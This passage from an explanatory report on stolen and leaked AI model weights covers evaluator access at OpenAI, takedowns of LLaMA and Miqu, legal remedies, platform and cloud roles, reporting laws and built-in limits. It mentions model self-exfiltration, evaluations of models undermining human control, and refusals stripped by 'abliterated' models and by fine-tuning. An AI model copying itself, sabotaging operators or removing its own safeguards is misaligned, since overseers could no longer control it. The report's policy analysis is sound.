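| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, using selected models, checkpoints and training records | Six staff for four months; can publish what employees say only with OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using its checkpoints and monitoring records | The first phase covers only this run |
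| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work, using a handful of models and their raw reasoning | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Transluce has a similar right, and will give its complete report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment for the work, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff who take part.

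These terms are better than those OpenAI described a year earlier, when its contracts required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything and treated all outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

The evaluators' access still falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, when he also spoke of "employee-like access". Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

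### Comparing an outside copy with the developer's best model

Some of these evaluators can test models that outsiders normally can't, so they could in principle check a claim that someone's copy beats everything the developer has. METR has come closest to the access needed for this. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Transluce can run some of its own tests on at least one internal-only model at OpenAI, though that model may not be the company's best.

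An evaluator could run the same unpublished tasks on the developer's model and the outside copy, and would need only text answers from the copy. If the copy's operator kept it private, however, the evaluator would need the operator's help, which a thief would have little reason to give.

None of the evaluators has announced such a comparison. Their current work covers alignment, safeguards and the effect of AI on research, and they would need the developer's agreement to extend it. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

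Publishing the result could be harder than obtaining it. Transluce couldn't report how an internal-only model had scored, and a developer might treat such a score as confidential even where its agreement doesn't forbid publication. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that an evaluator might be able to publish a verdict, such as "the outside copy is worse", but not the evidence behind it, so readers would have to trust the evaluator.

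The result would also go out of date quickly, because a 5-point lead on Epoch AI's index might last only about four months, as long as Apollo's pilot took. The developer could get an answer sooner by testing a publicly available copy against its own best model, but it has a stake in the result.

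## What can be done once an unauthorised copy is found

A developer that finds its weights online can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. It can ask websites to remove the file, and it can sue people who had no right to it. Platforms, cloud companies and governments can also act, and developers can build some limits into a model before anyone takes it.

### Takedown requests

On 20 March 2023, a company acting for Meta sent the code-sharing website GitHub a takedown notice for llama-dl, a repository that helped people download Meta's LLaMA model. *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) described Meta as "the copyright owner and/or the owner of exclusive rights" in LLaMA, which avoids a firm claim that copyright covers the weights. It also said that most or all of the repository's forks (copies made by other users) infringed in the same way, so GitHub applied the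 notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

Meta needed very little proof because the sender of a takedown notice under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) doesn't have to show a court anything. Websites have a strong reason to comply, since following the notice-and-takedown rules protects them from liability for their users' copyright infringement, according to GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*. But a user can object, and GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* says GitHub will then restore the content after 10 to 14 days unless the owner sues. The procedure covers only copyrighted material, and GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* says that facts, including data, generally don't qualify.

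Hugging Face handled one of Meta's requests more publicly. In *Legal issue(s)*, an employee, osanseviero, announced the request on the project's page and invited Meta and the project's owner to comment there. Hugging Face also publishes the takedown notices it receives.

On the page hosting Miqu, Mensch opened a request titled *Might consider attribution*, with no further text. Mistral didn't ask for the model to be removed. Some users responded by asking him to publish the full-precision model too. Another, furious with them, called Miqu a stolen early-access model and pointed out that Mistral had let it stay up. In a separate thread, *Ethical issue(s)*, a user suggested that Hugging Face remove the file out of respect for Mistral. One person replied that they would upload it again, and another said they were putting it on a file-sharing network.

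Neither company got its model out of circulation. Meta's notice removed one convenient way to get LLaMA, but copies remained on file-sharing networks, and four months later Meta published Llama 2. Mistral gave up on removal and kept the goodwill of people who used its open models. Miqu was old and compressed, so leaving it in circulation did Mistral little harm. A company whose best unreleased model had leaked would have much more reason to demand removal, as Meta did.

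### Legal claims over weights

Trade secret law probably fits stolen weights best. Under US federal law, the owner must show that the information is valuable because others don't have it, and that they took reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner must also show that the defendant obtained it improperly, or used or disclosed it with reason to know that someone else had done so. A court can award damages and order the defendant to stop. Serious cases can also be criminal. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking files about the company's AI hardware and software.

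This claim weakens once everybody can download the weights, because they are no longer secret. The original thief remains liable, but a claim against someone who finds the file a year later is much harder. The owner's case is also weaker if it was careless with the weights. Meta had given LLaMA to a large number of researchers, and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed the leaked model "quite openly", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. A defendant would have cited both facts as evidence of carelessness.

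**Contract law** is simpler, but it binds only the parties to an agreement. Mistral presumably had one with the customer whose employee leaked Miqu, and a watermark that differed between customers could have shown which customer was responsible. People who downloaded the file through 4chan had no agreement with Mistral. Meta's Llama licence has the same limit. It says that a licensee owns the derivative models it makes, but only "as between you and Meta", so the clause gives the licensee no rights against a third party.

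**Copyright** would bind even people who have no contract with the developer, and it is the basis of the takedown procedure, but nobody knows whether it protects weights. No US court appears to have decided the question. US copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 in a case about an AI-generated picture, and training software sets every weight automatically. A developer could answer that people chose the architecture, data and training methods, and that copyright protects compiled programs even though a machine produces them. That comparison is imperfect because a compiler translates instructions that a programmer wrote, while training extracts patterns from text written mostly by other people.

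If a case reaches court, the developer may get much better evidence. A US court can order the defendant to hand over its weights for inspection, and comparing the two sets of weights is far more reliable than judging a model by its answers. This helps only if the developer can identify the defendant and the court can enforce its order.

A legal notice is sometimes enough to get copies taken down. In May 2026, Meta sent one to Heretic, a project whose free software removes models' trained refusals. The project removed its Llama derivatives from every repository it controlled, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* reported that the exact claims had not been made public but probably concerned the Llama licence. Meta did not have to prove anything, but it was dealing with a named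 project that was easy to contact.

### Hosting platforms

A hosting platform can remove a copy without waiting for a court. Hugging Face bars content that infringes intellectual property, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, and can remove any content at its own discretion, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Terms of Service*.

It is less clear how Hugging Face uses this power. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the news publication Transformer, reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed their safeguards. Hugging Face forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for that.

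In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same creator stayed up, with a claim that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A derivative from someone else, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", also stayed up. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and left the others.

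These models came from weights that their developers had published, so the report contains no evidence of how quickly Hugging Face would remove stolen ones. But if the platform acts mainly on names and complaints, a stolen model with a harmless name could stay up until its developer noticed it. The platform could block exact copies automatically by their hashes, but this would miss a copy that someone had compressed or retrained.

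There is also an argument for leaving modified models up. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thinks that distributing them freely creates obvious risks, but he accepts that they help security professionals investigate flaws (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Hugging Face's staff needed an open-weight model for such an investigation in July. The argument is much weaker for stolen weights, since lawful models can do most of this defensive work.

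### Cloud providers

A thief without enough hardware has to rent it. The cloud company then knows who pays, which chips the customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves in and out. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that providers could use this information to verify customers and recognise large training runs without reading anyone's data.

A stolen model is much harder to recognise when someone is only running it. One server with eight accelerators can be enough, and many ordinary customers rent those. Retraining takes more hardware, but jobs on 100 or 200 accelerators are also common. A provider could compare customers' unencrypted files with a list of hashes from developers, but customers would have good reasons to object, and secure hardware would make the comparison impossible.

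Lawmakers have tried to give cloud companies a larger role. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large computer clusters to check their customers' identities and to be able to shut down the training of an advanced model, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Because the requirement was aimed at training, a customer who only ran a stolen model might not have attracted attention. No cloud provider appears to have publicly reported finding stolen weights on its machines.

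### When a developer has to report a theft

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, defined as models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these incidents include unauthorised access to the weights, or their modification or removal, "that results in death or bodily injury". Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

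A theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone therefore doesn't count as a critical safety incident. The developer must disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury to a suitable authority within 24 hours, which is faster than the usual deadline. But this rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so, read literally, it doesn't cover a dangerous theft before the first injury. If a theft leads to a catastrophe, such as an autonomous cyberattack that does more than a billion dollars of damage, the developer may have to report it under a separate heading, but only afterwards.

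New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, required developers to report certain incidents, including theft of weights, if there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review. In March 2026, Hochul signed amendments that replaced this rule with California's narrower wording.

| Rule | Which thefts count | Deadline | Status |
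|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Those that result in death or bodily injury | 15 days | In force |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | The same | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Any serious breach in which weights are taken | 5 days | Voluntary |

The New York details come from DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Illinois details come from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. Illinois will also require large developers to protect their weights against theft and tampering, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

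The EU's code has the most extensive reporting requirements. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of becoming aware that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", then updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This applies even if nobody is hurt. An ordinary theft by people seems to count, because the glossary defines exfiltration to include access or transfer by any "unauthorised actor". However, the chapter refers to breaches that the model's "involvement" led to, which could be taken to mean only those where the model helped.

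Developers can choose whether to sign the code, and Meta refused. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026.

None of the known leaks of 2022 to 2024 would have triggered these duties. Training the largest Llama 2 took about $6 \times 70 \times 10^9 \times 2 \times 10^{12} \approx 8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, using the common estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is less than a hundredth of California's threshold and less than a tenth of the $10^{25}$ at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Mistral trained Llama 2 further to make Miqu, but almost certainly not enough to reach either threshold.

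Congress has little information of its own. Around the end of September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI for data on all known attempts by hostile actors to take their weights, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. Two federal bills from 2026 cover related issues but don't directly address unauthorised copies. One would have NIST, the government's standards agency, write guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The other would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A shutdown order works against a company the government can find, but it would do nothing about a private copy abroad.

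### Limits built into the model

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes how it should act and why. If Claude gets strong evidence that its weights have been stolen, the constitution says it should openly withdraw its help and become "safely passive and non-participatory". But it should not deceive or sabotage the people running it, try to copy itself elsewhere, or resist being retrained or shut down.

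A stolen Claude that followed these instructions would be useless to a thief, at least until the thief retrained it. Anthropic accepts this weakness because it doesn't trust current methods for verifying an AI's motives and thinks a model that goes rogue, even for good reasons, is too dangerous. Claude could also be wrong about having been stolen. If it mistook a lawful customer for a thief, withholding help would be annoying, but sabotage could do serious damage.

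A thief also controls everything the model sees, and is unlikely to tell it that it has been stolen. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a test of how often Claude recognises that it has been stolen, or of how long the behaviour survives retraining. Evidence on other trained limits is discouraging, since a little further training can weaken refusals and undo password locks.

Hardware can provide a stronger limit. A developer can keep the weights encrypted and release the key only to an approved machine that proves which software it is running. A copy of the encrypted file is unusable without the key, but the protection ends if the decrypted weights get out. In October 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines and less than $1,000 of equipment extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors, which would let an attacker forge the proof.

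Some researchers have tried to tie the weights to the hardware. Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) trained image-recognition networks that worked properly only on a chip with a secret key, and accuracy dropped by 73% to 80% without the key. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), Clifford and colleagues aimed only to make a model inconvenient to use on other machines, for example by making it work badly when quantised. Neither method has a track record on frontier language models, and such a lock would also inconvenience a developer that runs its model on several kinds of chip.

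Other methods try to make weights resist harmful retraining:

- Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) simulated such retraining while they trained the model's safeguards. In their tests, the safeguards held up through hundreds of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but Qi and colleagues (2024) found that small changes to the tests could make safeguards of this kind fail.
- In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the data before pretraining, so the model never learned it. Their models, with 6.9 billion weights, withstood 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of such text. By comparison, Che and colleagues had undone the best methods for removing knowledge after training in 16 steps.

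Filtering is the most promising of these results, but it only keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model itself. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. A developer can leave out documents about pathogens without making the model much less useful to most customers, but a model that is good at finding and fixing software flaws will inevitably know a lot about attacking software.

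### Whether it is worth acting against a public copy

After LLaMA leaked, US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Meta that open models, "once released to the public, will always be available to bad actors". Experience with takedowns supports this claim. When the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on AI models that imitate real people, its users organised to save them, and more than 5,000 ended up on Hugging Face (404 Media, *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

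Those models were mostly small files, however, and Civitai had given users advance notice. Frontier models are much harder to pass around. On a connection that uploads 100 megabits a second, a 35-gigabyte compressed copy of a model like Miqu takes about 47 minutes, while the 1.56-terabyte file of Kimi K3 takes almost 35 hours. Most people could not run the larger model at home, so they would need a hosting company, which has assets and can be identified and served with legal demands.

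Delaying an outsider who wants to compete with the developer also has some value. At the recent rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, a two-month delay would put the outsider about 2.3 points further behind the frontier.

Legal risk probably matters most for retraining. A company that built a product like Cursor's Composer 2 from stolen weights would have to hide their origin from its partners, investors, staff and customers. Cursor couldn't keep its base model secret for even a day. The law can therefore deter many of the companies best equipped to improve a stolen model. It does little about anonymous hobbyists, who are hard to find but have less computing power, and almost nothing about a state that runs the model in secret.

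Woodward made a similar point to Stokel-Walker about modified models. Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that is different from offering the finished product to everyone. A takedown can't recall a stolen model, but it can keep the model away from people who would use it only if it were easy to get. Speed matters because every download before the takedown is another copy that someone can upload again.
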